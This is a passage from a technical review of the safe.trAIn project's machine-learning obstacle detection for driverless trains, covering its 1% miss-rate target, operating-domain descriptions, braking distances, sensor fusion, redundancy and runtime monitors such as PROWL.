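A target of 1% preserves today's level of safety only if drivers miss at least one obstacle in a hundred. The project's experts derived the figure by risk analysis, not by measuring how often drivers miss obstacles. A single percentage also covers cases that differ greatly in difficulty, since a lorry on a sunny level crossing is much easier to see than a person in dark clothes beyond the reach of the headlights.

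Another project, ATO-Sense, studied in more detail what drivers perceive. *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit* (Milius, Cogan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with trained drivers in two simulators, one at TU Berlin and one at the German Aerospace Center. The drivers watched the track and sounded the horn when an object appeared. The researchers varied the object's size and contrast, the speed of the train and the train protection system. They also ran an online version with people who were not drivers.

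Size, contrast and speed all significantly affected reaction time, in the same direction in both simulators. Size had at least twice as much influence as contrast. The researchers used the results to build a model that predicts reaction times for particular situations.

Meller and colleagues describe ATO-Sense as measuring how reliably and how quickly people recognise obstacles. But Milius and colleagues define performance as reaction time, and none of their four main questions is about how often drivers miss something. A result such as "drivers react more slowly to small objects" is useful for deciding when a detector should respond, but it can't confirm or refute the 1% figure.

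Their review of earlier research gives reasons to doubt that drivers have a constant error rate. A normal eye can separate high-contrast lines 30 centimetres apart from one kilometre away. A person half a metre wide is therefore not much bigger than the smallest detail a driver can make out at that distance, even in good light. Sharp vision also covers only about three degrees around the point the driver is looking at. The usable field of view narrows further with fatigue, at high speed, and when there is rarely anything to notice at its edge.

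The last effect is a particular problem here. A driver on open track may wait years for a dangerous obstacle, while a participant in an experiment knows that objects will appear. Drivers in a simulator are probably more alert than drivers at the end of a night shift, so even a miss rate measured in a simulator might be lower than the rate in real operation.

Nobody in safe.trAIn measured how often drivers miss obstacles, so a detector that misses 1% could be better or worse than a driver. It would be a clear improvement if drivers miss 3% of obstacles, but worse if they miss 0.3%.

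### Which obstacles drivers meet

Rosić and colleagues surveyed 68 train drivers in Serbia about the dangerous events in their careers, which had lasted 21.7 years on average. The last column is calculated from their numbers.

| Encounter | Collisions | Near misses | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another train | 7 | 6 | 54% |
| Object endangering the train | 27 | 54 | 33% |
| Level crossing | 69 | 217 | 24% |
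| Person | 53 | 255 | 17% |
| Large animal | 18 | 37 | 33% |
| All | 174 | 569 | 23% |

The numbers are rough because most drivers remembered exact counts only for collisions with trains, landslides and people, and gave approximate frequencies for the rest. The collisions with people include suicides. Only three of the drivers had worked solely on passenger trains.

People and level crossings account for 80% of the encounters and for most of the casualties in European figures. According to Rosić and colleagues, 250 to 300 people die at level crossings every year and moving trains kill more than 600 others, not counting suicides. Collisions with heavy immovable objects could be the most serious for passengers but are very rare. Every miss counts equally towards the 1% target, so a detector could meet it while being better at finding fallen trees than people. It would be safer to require 99%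 detection for each of the two groups.

The survey also allows a rough check on the claim that a train meets less than one dangerous obstacle a year. The 68 drivers reported 743 events in about 1,476 years of work, or about one every two years per driver. Several drivers share a train, so the rate per train is higher. If four drivers take turns on a busy regional train, it would have about two such encounters a year. Serbian lines may differ from German ones, and some near misses may have required no action, but the claim still looks less secure than the project's wording suggests. Above one encounter a year, IEC 61508 would require an hourly rate instead of a PFD.

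### Is it enough to be as good as a driver?

In the survey, nearly a quarter of encounters ended in a collision, but drivers may have overlooked fewer obstacles than that. A driver can see an obstacle and still hit it, because a train often needs several hundred metres to stop, and a car may drive onto a level crossing when the train is only a hundred metres away.

A railway can't confirm a 1% miss rate by counting collisions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 obstacles appear too late for any train to stop, and that the driver overlooks 1% of the others. The train then hits 200 + 8 = 208 obstacles. If the driver overlooked 2%, it would hit 216. Doubling the miss rate raises the number of collisions by only about 4%, which would be very hard to notice in accident statistics.

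The example also shows that a low miss rate doesn't guarantee a safe train. A detector could find every obstacle but recognise each one a little later than a driver would, so that the train can't stop in time for 250 of the 1,000. Its recall would be 100%, but it would lead to 42 more collisions than the driver. A comparison with drivers therefore has to include the distance at which they recognise an obstacle, which the reaction times from ATO-Sense could help to estimate.

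CSM-RA doesn't require a new system to do better than people, though one could argue for this, especially if laser scanners can detect obstacles in the dark. Rosić and colleagues see no strong grounds for making it a condition of approval either, since European rail safety is improving anyway. However, they point out that without a driver, responsibility for accidents shifts to those who design and approve the system. The public may be less forgiving when a company's detector misses a child than when a tired driver does, even if both happen equally often.

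### What counts as a miss

The PFD is the probability that the detector fails on an occasion when the train needs it. Recall is comparable to the PFD only if it is calculated per whole encounter, but machine-learning developers often calculate it per image or per object.

For example, a train travelling at 100 km/h might need about 390 metres to stop. A person comes into view 556 metres ahead, which is 20 seconds away at that speed, and the camera takes ten images a second. One detector finds the person in every other image from the start. Another finds nothing for ten seconds and then finds the person in every image. Both have a recall of 50% per image. With the first detector, the train stops in time. With the second, it starts braking with only 278 metres left and hits the person.

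Recall per object can also understate how safe a detector is. If five people stand together on the track and the detector finds four, its recall per object is 80%, but the train brakes for all five.

The chance of missing a person throughout an encounter can't be calculated by multiplying the miss rates for single images, because the misses aren't independent. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a detector that can't distinguish a dark coat from a dark hedge will probably fail in ten images in a row. If a detector misses a person in 30% of images, multiplying gives a chance of 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, for ten misses in a row, which is too low.

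According to Zeller, the project evaluates recall on a set of scenarios and uses the definition of the safety functions to count hits and misses. This is close to counting encounters, as long as a detection counts only if it comes early enough for the train to react.

The measured miss rate depends on the choice of scenarios. Suppose a test set contains 900 daytime scenes, with one miss, and 100 night scenes, with nine. The overall miss rate is 10 in 1,000, exactly on target, but at night the detector misses 9%. On a line with many night trains, its real miss rate would be well above 1%. The word "overall" in the project's aim allows this averaging, so the safety case must justify the mix of scenes and include enough of them to make 1% statistically credible.

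### False alarms

The target sets no limit on false alarms. Suppose a train runs for 4,000 hours a year and stops for one real obstacle in that time. If its detector also gives one false alarm every 100 hours, the train would make 40 unnecessary stops a year.

Railways usually treat stopping as the safe response, but Rosić and colleagues warn that emergency braking can cause a derailment in the worst case. With no staff on board, dealing with an unplanned stop would also take much longer.

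Drivers avoid many unnecessary stops by judging what they see. According to Rosić and colleagues, a driver who sees a railway worker on the track will usually just sound the horn, because workers are trained to move away in time. For a small child, the driver will start braking from much further away. Drivers also consider people's body language. A detector that braked for every person would stop traffic near every work site. The railway would therefore need a separate limit on unnecessary stops, which cannot be derived from a target for missed obstacles.

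## What the train must detect, where, and under which conditions

To test whether a detector misses at most one obstacle in a hundred, testers must know what counts as an obstacle, how far ahead the detector must find it and in what weather. Deutsche Bahn's rulebook requires drivers to watch for irregularities but doesn't specify any of these. Röhrig lists two other parts of the rulebook, on conduct and on braking in case of danger, which cover what drivers do after they notice an irregularity.

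Siemens Mobility therefore wrote its own requirements and marked each one as relevant to safety or not. According to Meller and colleagues, these requirements include the distance at which the detector must recognise an object, depending on the object's size and reflectivity and the brightness of the scene. Such a requirement might be to report a person 1.2 metres tall in dark clothes from at least 200 metres away at 10 lux. A test engineer can set up this scene and record a pass or fail, which is impossible with an instruction like "watch for irregularities".

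### Persons and heavy obstacles

The project named its two safety functions after the people they protect.

| Function | Who is at risk | What the detector must find |
|---|---|---|
| "Person on track" | Someone outside the train | People on or beside the train's own track |
| "Passenger in train" | Everyone on board | Objects that could endanger the train, such as fallen trees or landslides |

Detecting people is easier to specify than detecting objects, although a child lying between the rails looks very different from an adult standing. For objects, mass matters most, but neither a camera nor a laser scanner can measure it. A cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size look much alike from 400 metres. The requirements therefore have to use an object's size and type as a substitute for its mass, so the train will probably stop for some empty boxes.

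*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists similar goals but also covers people in the suction area, where the air flow of a passing train can endanger them even if the train does not touch them. It also makes avoiding unjustified emergency braking a separate safety goal.

### Which objects call for a reaction

The requirements sort objects into classes, including people, animals, other road users, and landmarks and other static objects. The railway operator must then draw up a black list of objects the train must react to and a white list of objects it need not react to. For example, after the Czech railcar EDITA stopped for a hare, an operator could put hares on the white list and keep cattle on the black list. It makes sense to leave these lists to the operator because lines differ.

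Some objects will be on neither list, and the cautious default is to react to them. For example, a sofa on the track should stop the train even if sofas are not listed. With this default, leaving an object off the lists leads to an unnecessary stop instead of a collision, provided that the sensors detect the object.

### Three zones in front of the train

The reaction also depends on where the object is. The project divided the area ahead into three zones around the clearance profile, the space the train needs as it moves along the track.

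| Zone | Position | Reaction to an object |
|---|---|---|
| Observation zone | The widest area around and ahead of the train | Identify it and keep monitoring it |
| Warning zone | Close to the clearance profile | Prepare for precautions or an emergency procedure |
| Danger zone | Next to the clearance profile or overlapping it | Start a safety reaction immediately to prevent a collision |

Because the zones follow the track round curves, the detector must work out where the rails go before it can place an object in a zone. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) identifies this need to relate obstacles to the track as a difference from road vehicles. The task gets harder with distance. At 600 metres, a direction error of 0.4 degrees shifts an object's estimated position sideways by about four metres, roughly the distance between two parallel tracks. The train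 might then brake for a worker on the neighbouring track or ignore one on its own track.

Meller and colleagues write that any object entering the danger zone triggers an immediate reaction. Taken literally, this would override the white list, so the operator's lists presumably apply first.

Stations are another difficulty because passengers on the platform stand very close to the arriving train, so a warning zone of fixed width could be full of people at every stop. Hunter (2025), in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, makes the more general point that hazards and safe operating limits change when a train changes its mode of running. The zones probably need different widths or rules at platforms.

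### The 600-metre range

safe.trAIn required a detection range of 600 metres, which its prototype did not reach. Whether 600 metres is far enough depends on the train's braking distance:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) and an assumed deceleration of 0.8 m/s², the train needs 44.4² / 1.6, or about 1,230 metres, to stop. This is twice the detection range. The table shows how the stopping distance changes with speed and with slightly better brakes.

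| Speed | Braking distance at 0.8 m/s² | Braking distance at 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 310 m | 250 m |
| 100 km/h | 480 m | 390 m |
| 120 km/h | 690 m | 560 m |
| 140 km/h | 950 m | 760 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,230 m | 990 m |

A range of 600 metres is enough up to about 110 km/h in the first case and 125 km/h in the second. The second case seems realistic for faster trains, judging by German signalling. Distant signals, which announce the next main signal, normally stand 1,000 metres before it, and trains may pass them at up to 160 km/h. To stop at the main signal from that speed, a train must brake at an average of about 1 m/s². Braking can be much weaker on wet or leaf-covered rails.

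The calculation leaves out the time the detector needs to confirm an obstacle and the time the brakes need to build up force. If these together take five seconds, the maximum speed when braking at 0.8 m/s² falls from about 110 to 98 km/h.

A train travelling at 160 km/h that starts braking 600 metres before a person would still hit them at about 115 km/h. Braking would give the person only about two more seconds to get away. Sounding the horn at once may be more useful here than braking, though the train should do both.

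In *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024) argue for a much narrower use of on-board sensors because braking distances are long. They consider the sensors applicable only to trains running on sight, meaning slowly enough to stop short of anything visible, and to special cases such as entering or leaving a station. This restriction follows if the train must be able to stop in front of every obstacle.

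safe.trAIn only has to match the driver, who often can't stop in time either. Thomas and Conrad cite a 2024 study by Lahneche and colleagues, according to which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. A detector with a range of 600 metres might therefore be as good as a driver at 160 km/h and still fail to prevent most collisions.

The comparison alone, however, doesn't yield the figure of 600 metres. Meller and colleagues cite Hinzen (1993), who puts a driver's probability of error at 1%. This figure supports the target for the miss rate but doesn't determine how far a detector must see.

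### Describing the operating conditions

These requirements apply only under stated conditions, since no detector can find a person at 600 metres in thick fog. The operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry, is the written description of the conditions in which the automated train may run. It covers weather, light, geography, infrastructure and other traffic.

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon explain that the road standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which covers the real conditions a vehicle may meet. If a line has thick fog on 20 days a year, fog is part of its target domain even if the detector cannot handle it. The ODD may exclude fog, but the railway then needs a plan for those 20 days.

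Fraunhofer led the work on the ODD in safe.trAIn. *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr* (Weiß, Drabek et al.) distinguishes a taxonomy from a description. The taxonomy is a general hierarchy of conditions that rail vehicles can encounter, each with a measurable scale or a set of options. A description uses these categories to state the conditions for a particular case, such as one line. The following invented entry for fog shows how the parts fit together.

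| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Category in the taxonomy | Environmental conditions |
| Sub-category | Fog |
| Attribute and unit | Visibility, in metres |
| Description for one line | 600 to 10,000 metres |
| Restriction, either true or false | Visibility is at least 600 metres |
| Measured value in one recorded scene | 350 to 400 metres, so the scene is outside the ODD |

The project found no software for writing such entries when it started, so Fraunhofer developed a tool called the ODD Workbench. Engineers type the entries in a simple formal language, much like program code, and the tool tracks versions. One layer can describe people, another can describe buildings, and a third can combine the two for a particular application. Other users can browse the result as a tree and hide everything that doesn't concern them.

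### From the description to the running train

The operational design domain (ODD) affects nearly every later step. For example, if it includes fog with visibility as low as 600 metres, the developers need sensors that work in those conditions. Meller and colleagues report that the choice of sensors varied greatly with the operating rules and surroundings. The partners dropped a planned analysis of reliability and maintenance because there was no fixed set of sensors.

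The training data must then contain enough foggy scenes. To check this, the Workbench can translate the image labels into ODD attributes and chart the overlaps and gaps. Because the check depends on the labels, it can't show whether the data include people lying down if the labels record only "person".

For testing, Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing the ODD into many small pieces called micro-ODDs, an idea they take from Schleiss and colleagues. One micro-ODD might be "adult beside straight track, light fog, dusk". For each one, the developers confirm that the training data represent it and that the detector performs well enough. This would expose weaknesses that are not visible in an overall miss rate. The project also drew its test scenarios from the ODD.

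During operation, the train has to notice when conditions leave the ODD. A visibility sensor could do this for fog, while monitors for out-of-distribution input look for images unlike the training data. Meller and colleagues name three possible consequences:

- The train runs more slowly.
- A human provides additional supervision.
- Fully automatic operation stops.

Running slower is the most attractive option because it keeps the service going. At a visibility of 200 metres and a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², a train could stop within the visible distance from 64 km/h, or from somewhat less once reaction time is included. But this works only if the detector remains reliable at short range in fog. The developers would have to show that separately, so slow running in fog in effect becomes a second ODD with its own tests.

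Human supervision is straightforward at GoA3 if the attendant can drive. At GoA4 the supervisor sits in a control centre and relies on the train's cameras, which the same fog obscures. Stopping the train avoids driving without a clear view, but on a single-track line it blocks every train behind.

### DIN DKE SPEC 99004

The project's taxonomy was the starting point for DIN DKE SPEC 99004, *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN, May 2025), which is available free of charge. Fraunhofer initiated and led work on the specification, and railway experts from outside the project helped revise the taxonomy. The specification has two main parts, a taxonomy and a life cycle for the ODD.

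The taxonomy's three top-level categories are scenery elements such as tracks and buildings, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as people and other trains. The life cycle runs from the operational concept through risk analysis, requirements and design to monitoring in service. Several of its early phases have almost the same names as those in EN 50126, which should make the life cycle easier for railway engineers to use. The document also sketches applications to obstacle detection, visual inspection of trains for maintenance, and remote driving.

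The three categories come from the road sector, where separate documents cover different parts of the job.

| Document | Sector | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| PAS 1883 (2020) | Road | A taxonomy |
| ISO 34503 (2023) | Road | A taxonomy based on PAS 1883 and a general format for definitions |
| ASAM OpenODD | Road | A formal way of writing ODD descriptions for exchange and reuse |
| DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) | Rail | A rail taxonomy and a life cycle for the ODD |

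ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* explains that such formats are needed to share, compare and reuse descriptions. The rail document, SPEC 99004, covers more of the development process than its road counterpart, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). SPEC 99004 has sections on strategies for testing, monitoring and balancing the data, while the ISO document leaves out basic test procedures and monitoring requirements for the attributes.

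Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon developed their rail taxonomy by keeping some road attributes, redesigning or removing others, and adding new ones. According to them, a road taxonomy would not have worked unchanged, because trains need much longer to brake, can't swerve, and normally have a section of track to themselves, and because train drivers have duties that road drivers don't.

DIN states that SPEC 99004 contains no ODD descriptions for individual lines and no guidance on assessing them. The document also sets no requirements for the ODD of a safety function such as detecting persons in a hazardous area. A developer can use it to describe fog in terms an assessor will understand, but not to justify a limit of 600 metres in a safety case. Its drafting procedure did not require all interested parties to take part, so it has less authority than a full standard.

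### Can the description be complete?

Nobody can list every object that might turn up on open track. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites four newspaper reports from 2014 to 2022 of people throwing bicycles onto German overhead lines, including one about a freight train that got caught. A team listing dangerous objects on the track could easily forget a bicycle hanging above it.

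Even a perfect list of conditions would create too many combinations. Twenty attributes with four values each produce 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) cites this "state explosion problem" as one reason to doubt that ODDs suit the railway. It favors an Operational Domain Model, which does not depend on the system being developed.

Hunter also prefers this model, but gives a reason to think the problem is smaller on rails. The railway is structured and repeatable, so engineers can analyse safety route by route instead of looking for one solution for all lines. A team could film every metre of a 30-kilometre branch line and list all its signals, bridges and crossings. Route-by-route analysis helps much less with people, animals and weather.

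safe.trAIn's answer was to argue from the process. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024), in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*, regard an inadequate ODD as a major safety concern because the requirements, the tests and the safety case all depend on it. They propose a procedure for defining and maintaining the ODD that also produces evidence of "sufficient completeness and consistency". The word "sufficient" is important, since they do not promise a list of everything. They tried the approach on a fully automated train.

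Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe how the work went in the project:

1. Fraunhofer collected material from the car industry, existing formal descriptions of the railway and the requirements for the system.
2. It built a first structure and a prototype description for one example.
3. Groups of experts reviewed the prototype in workshops and said what they needed from it.
4. The partners used a machine-readable version for selected tasks in the current prototype of the detector.
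5. Fraunhofer revised the ODD and the tools, with regular feedback from representatives of the expert groups.

The evidence for completeness is that people with different knowledge searched for gaps and that the developers had to work with the result. A signalling engineer may notice that a type of signal is missing when an AI specialist would not. The project could rely more on software for consistency. If one team defines night by the clock and another by the light level, the Workbench can map the two definitions to each other and show where they disagree.

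This is a reasonable reply, and it is hard to think of a better one, but it mainly shows that the team was careful. It doesn't show how much is still missing, and experts from the same industry may all overlook the same things.

A railway could also roughly measure how often objects missing from the taxonomy appear on a line. If staff watch 1,000 hours of video from the line and find none, the rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a train running 4,000 hours a year might meet a dozen, though most would probably be harmless.

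The project found at least one such gap by using the ODD. When Fraunhofer ran a monitor for unknown objects on recordings from the project's test site, the monitor flagged a small signal between two tracks because the ODD classes did not include that kind of signal. In service, the omission could have stopped the train every time it passed the signal. Adding the signal to the ODD classes is easy, but the developers then have to check whether the training and test data contain enough examples of it.

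## The detection system, its redundancy and its runtime monitors

safe.trAIn combined several detectors to reach its target of missing at most 1% of dangerous obstacles. According to Zeller, this redundancy should compensate for faults and imperfections in individual components, and the project made it one of the five pillars of its safety case. Siemens Mobility designed the overall system, and several partners contributed components.

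### From the sensors to the brakes

Meller and colleagues divide the system into five functions. The division follows the JDL model, a scheme for combining sensor data that came out of American defence research and that engineers have used for decades. If a person is standing on the track 400 metres ahead, the functions would work roughly like this:

| Function | Task in this example |
|---|---|
| Detect | Find a person in the camera image and a cluster of points in the laser measurements |
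| Build scene | Merge both into one object and add the track and the train's position and speed |
| Analyse scene | Work out that the object is in the danger zone of the train's own track |
| Assess situation | Decide that the train has to brake |
| Monitor | Check the other four functions while they run |

Building the scene produces an environment model in which all information refers to the same moment and the same coordinates. At 100 km/h, a train covers 14 metres in half a second. Without synchronisation, a camera image and a laser scan taken half a second apart would place the same person at two points 14 metres apart, and the system might treat that person as two people.

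The request to brake then goes to other equipment. Zeller's overview of a GoA3/4 train lists perception separately from an "incident prevention module" and from traction and brakes.

The EU-Rail project R2DATO accepted the five-function architecture as a reference. The architecture does not specify which algorithms carry out each function, so the partners could try several. Siemens Mobility's more detailed component diagram is a "150% model", which contains more components than any one version of the system uses, and testers choose which ones to switch on. This is practical for research, but it means safe.trAIn has no single detector whose miss rate one could quote.

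### The detectors

Zeller's block diagram contains detectors for camera and lidar data. A lidar is a laser scanner that measures distances by timing reflected pulses.

| Component | Sensor | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Track detector | Camera | Yes |
| Person and large-obstacle detectors | Camera | Yes |
| Learned object detector | Lidar | Yes |
| Conventional object detector | Lidar | No |

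The track detector marks the rails in the image and converts them into a three-dimensional course, using the camera's calibration and railway-specific constraints. One such constraint could be the fixed distance between the rails, which is 1,435 mm on standard track. With a camera that resolves 100 pixels per degree, the rails appear about 82 pixels apart at 100 metres but only 14 at 600 metres, where a one-pixel error shifts the estimated distance by more than 40 metres.

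Siemens Mobility supplied two kinds of person detector. One uses panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "person" or "rail" and distinguishes individual people. Its developers fine-tuned the network on railway images.

Fraunhofer tested this detector on images from RailSem19, a public collection taken from trains and trams. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues report that it found only 849 of 4,995 pedestrians, or 17%, with 69 false alarms. Many of the missed people were tiny in the image or in crowded streets, so this figure isn't comparable with the 99% target, which concerns people in danger from the train. People who appear small still matter, however, because at the required range of 600 metres an adult is only 17 pixels tall with the camera in the example above. An adult is 36 pixels tall at about 290 metres, and the testers assumed that the detector should not miss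 anyone of that height.

The other person detector is a radial-basis-function network, which has only three layers. Each unit in the middle layer stores a typical pattern, called a centre, and responds more strongly the closer the input is to it. A common formula is:

response = exp(−distance² / (2 × width²))

The output layer adds up the weighted responses. Meller and colleagues value this network because its decisions are easy to explain. A reviewer can look up which stored patterns produced a decision. An input far from every centre produces almost no response, which could warn that the scene is unfamiliar. But a scene with no person in it also produces a weak response, so the system must distinguish the two cases.

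The large-obstacle detector builds on foundation models, which are large networks that others have already trained on huge collections of general images. This makes sense for landslides and fallen trees because the partners had few pictures of them on railway tracks.

The conventional lidar detector needs no training images. A typical method removes the ground points, groups the rest, and treats any sufficiently large group on the track as an obstacle, even if the software cannot classify it. Engineers can review such code with ordinary railway methods, and the detector works in the dark. However, it is weak at long range. If a scanner sends out a beam every 0.1 degrees, the beams are 70 centimetres apart at 400 metres, so a person half a metre wide might reflect two or three points or none.

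Siemens Mobility also made a digital map of the project's test line, on the site of the Havelländische Eisenbahn (HVLE), a German freight railway. According to Meller and colleagues, the hard part was merging the centre lines of the tracks at switches and crossings. The system uses the map and a satellite position to work out where the track goes, even round a bend outside the camera's view. But if it placed the train on the wrong branch after a switch, it would search the wrong track for obstacles.

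### Three levels of fusion

Fusion is the merging of data from different sensors and detectors. Low-level fusion combines measurements of the same kind, such as the point clouds of two lidars. Mid-level fusion combines two-dimensional and three-dimensional data, such as a box around a person in the camera image and the lidar points inside it. High-level fusion combines the finished detections from all sources and tracks each object over time.

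High-level fusion uses a Kalman filter for properties such as position. The filter predicts where an object should be now and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the filter predicts a person at 400 metres with a standard error of 6 metres, and a new measurement gives 394 metres with an error of 3 metres:

- weight of the new measurement = 6² / (6² + 3²) = 0.8
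- new estimate = 400 + 0.8 × (394 − 400) = 395.2 metres
- new error = √((1 − 0.8) × 6²) ≈ 2.7 metres

The new estimate is more certain than either source alone. Meller and colleagues report that repeated updates significantly improve the accuracy of an object's properties and the confidence that it exists. This is true if errors vary from one measurement to the next. If a badly aligned camera places every object 10 metres too far away, the filter will report the wrong distance with growing confidence.

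For the questions of whether an object exists and what it is, the system uses Dempster–Shafer combination. Unlike ordinary probability, this method lets each source assign part of its belief to "don't know". Two sources might report the following about a possible obstacle:

| | Obstacle | No obstacle | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lidar | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

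The bottom row comes from multiplying every camera value by every lidar value. The products in which both sources report an obstacle, or one does and the other is inconclusive, add up to 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.63 for "obstacle". The contradictory products, in which one source reports an obstacle and the other reports none, add up to 0.17. The method discards them and divides the other sums by the remaining 0.83, which gives 0.76 for "obstacle".

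At night the camera detector could assign nearly all its belief to "don't know", so that the fused result depends almost entirely on the lidar. This works only if the detector can detect when the camera cannot see. If it reports nothing and the fusion treats that as "no obstacle", the missing report will count as evidence against a person the lidar has detected.

### AND logic and OR logic

The system also needs a rule for how many sources must report an object before the train reacts. OR logic requires only one source, while AND logic requires all of them. The following figures assume two channels with independent errors, each of which misses 10% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 2% of kilometres.

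| Rule | Missed obstacles | Kilometres with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10% | 2% |
| OR | 1% | 4% |
| AND | 19% | 0.04% |

OR logic reaches the safety target but doubles the false alarms. AND logic nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost twice as many obstacles as a single channel. Meller and colleagues describe high-level fusion as a combination of both rules that balances safety against availability. For example, the system could require two out of three channels to report an obstacle. With the same error rates, it would miss 2.8% of obstacles and give a false alarm on 0.12% of kilometres. It would reach the 1% target only if each channel missed fewer than 6% of obstacles.

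### When two channels fail together

The OR result depends on independence. In general, the share of obstacles that two channels both miss is:

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses

If channel A misses 100 of 1,000 obstacles and channel B misses 10% of obstacles whether or not A detects them, B misses 10 of those 100, and the system misses 1% overall. If B instead misses half of the obstacles that A misses, the system misses 50 of the 1,000, or 5%. B could still have an overall miss rate of 10%, so testing each channel separately would not reveal the difference.

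Fog is an obvious reason why channels fail together, because it weakens both camera images and laser reflections. Suppose there is fog in 10% of encounters. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles in clear air and 64% in fog, which again makes 10% overall. Even if the channels are independent within each kind of weather, their shared misses are:

0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64² ≈ 0.042

The pair therefore misses 4.2% of obstacles, four times as many as simple multiplication gives. In clear air it would miss 0.16%, so excluding fog from the operational design domain (ODD) would help the railway more here than slightly better detectors would.

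Darkness affects cameras much more than lidar, which emits its own light. At night, a lidar is therefore a much better backup for a camera than a second camera detector is. Clothing that reflects little light can still cause problems for both sensors.

Channels with different designs can still fail in the same way if they share training data. For example, two networks with different structures may both overlook people lying down if their common training images contain hardly any. Meller and colleagues list OSDaR23, a public set of railway sensor data, and recordings from earlier Siemens research as training data for the various learned components. The partners supplied this data to the whole consortium, which was efficient but does not help make the components independent.

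The channels also share the components downstream of them. If the track detector places the rails four metres too far to the left, the system may classify a person on the track as beside it, even when both the camera and the lidar have detected the person correctly. Mid-level fusion also links the channels, because it merges camera and lidar data before high-level fusion compares the results.

The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, and notes that a capability can be available overall but insufficient in one region around the vehicle. On a train, the critical region is far ahead. If the camera reached 600 metres and the lidar 250, the system would have two channels only for the nearest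 250 metres. A train braking at 0.8 m/s² needs all 250 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so at higher speeds, if the camera missed an obstacle, the lidar would detect it too late for the train to stop.

The project used two tools to examine such questions. A "capability matrix" compared the detection paths by what each can do and how well people can explain its decisions. The second tool was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part can fail, what the consequences would be and what would prevent or reveal the failure. An entry for a camera might list a dirty lens as the failure, lower contrast that hides people as the consequence, and a check on image sharpness as the countermeasure.

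Siemens analysed four components in this way as examples: the camera, the track detector, mid-level fusion and high-level fusion. The choice is sensible because a fault in the track detector or the fusion can spoil the results of several detectors. The team then used an FMEA of the whole system to add safety measures to the architecture step by step. But the four component analyses did not include the lidar or the detectors for persons and large obstacles. An FMEA also normally considers one failure at a time. It can indicate that fog will affect two channels, but not how many obstacles both will miss.

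### Monitors for the fusion

Two monitors check high-level fusion while the train is running. The late-fusion monitor is outside the fusion and checks whether the fusion's results meet predefined conditions. One condition could be that every object confirmed by two detectors also appears in the output.

The high-level supervisor is in the data path and checks the list of objects for meaning and continuity. A person listed as six metres tall or moving at 200 km/h would fail the check on meaning, and a person who is on the track in one list but missing a tenth of a second later would fail the check on continuity.

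These checks can catch software faults and objects that the fusion loses, but not a person whom no detector has reported, because that person never enters the list. Comparing independent channels could reveal the miss if at least one of them found the person.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for automated road vehicles, makes more direct use of such comparisons. It has an AI-based perception path and a separate, simpler backup path without AI. If the models in the AI path contradict each other, a function monitor excludes the inconsistent ones from the fusion. A switch can also hand over to the backup path. A separate anomaly monitor records unusual scenes for later training. In any such design, it is difficult to decide which source is wrong, since the one that differs from the rest may be the only one that has detected the obstacle.

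### PROWL, a monitor for unknown objects

Detectors trained on fixed classes may ignore anything outside them. A shopping trolley on the rails is neither a person nor a tree, and a network might treat it as background. Out-of-distribution detection looks for such input. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, presented a method called PROWL, which Fraunhofer then used in safe.trAIn. It needs no training on railway images and works as follows:

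1. Experts list the classes of object that the ODD allows for, such as rails, signals and people.
2. For each class, the developers take a few example images with the object outlined. DINOv2, a foundation model trained on 142 million images, turns each example into a list of numbers, the prototype.
3. In operation, the same model processes the camera image, and PROWL compares each part of it with all the prototypes.
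4. Parts that resemble no prototype closely enough count as unknown.
5. A second program, CutLER, outlines whole objects without naming them. If most of an object's pixels are unknown, PROWL marks the entire object as unknown.

For step 4, PROWL rescales the similarity scores and turns them round, so that high values mean unfamiliar:

unfamiliarity = 1 − (similarity − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

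The default threshold is 0.55. If the similarities in an image range from 0.2 to 0.9, a pixel with a similarity of 0.4 has an unfamiliarity of 0.71 and counts as unknown, while one with a similarity of 0.7 has an unfamiliarity of 0.29 and keeps its class.

The minimum and maximum in the formula appear to come from the current image. If so, the least familiar pixel always has the value 1, even on a clear track where everything is known. Without the outlines from step 5, PROWL would therefore mark something in every image.

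Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured performance on three sets of road images containing unknown objects. Average precision summarises how well the method separates unknown from known pixels, with 100% as a perfect score. The false-positive rate is the share of known pixels that PROWL wrongly marks as unknown when the threshold is set to find 95% of the unknown ones.

| Test set | Average precision without outlines | Average precision with CutLER | False-positive rate without outlines | False-positive rate with CutLER |
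|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 46% | 75% | 26.6% | 1.8% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 61% | 70% | 20.3% | 8.2% |
| RoadObstacle | 11% | 74% | 47.0% | 5.6% |

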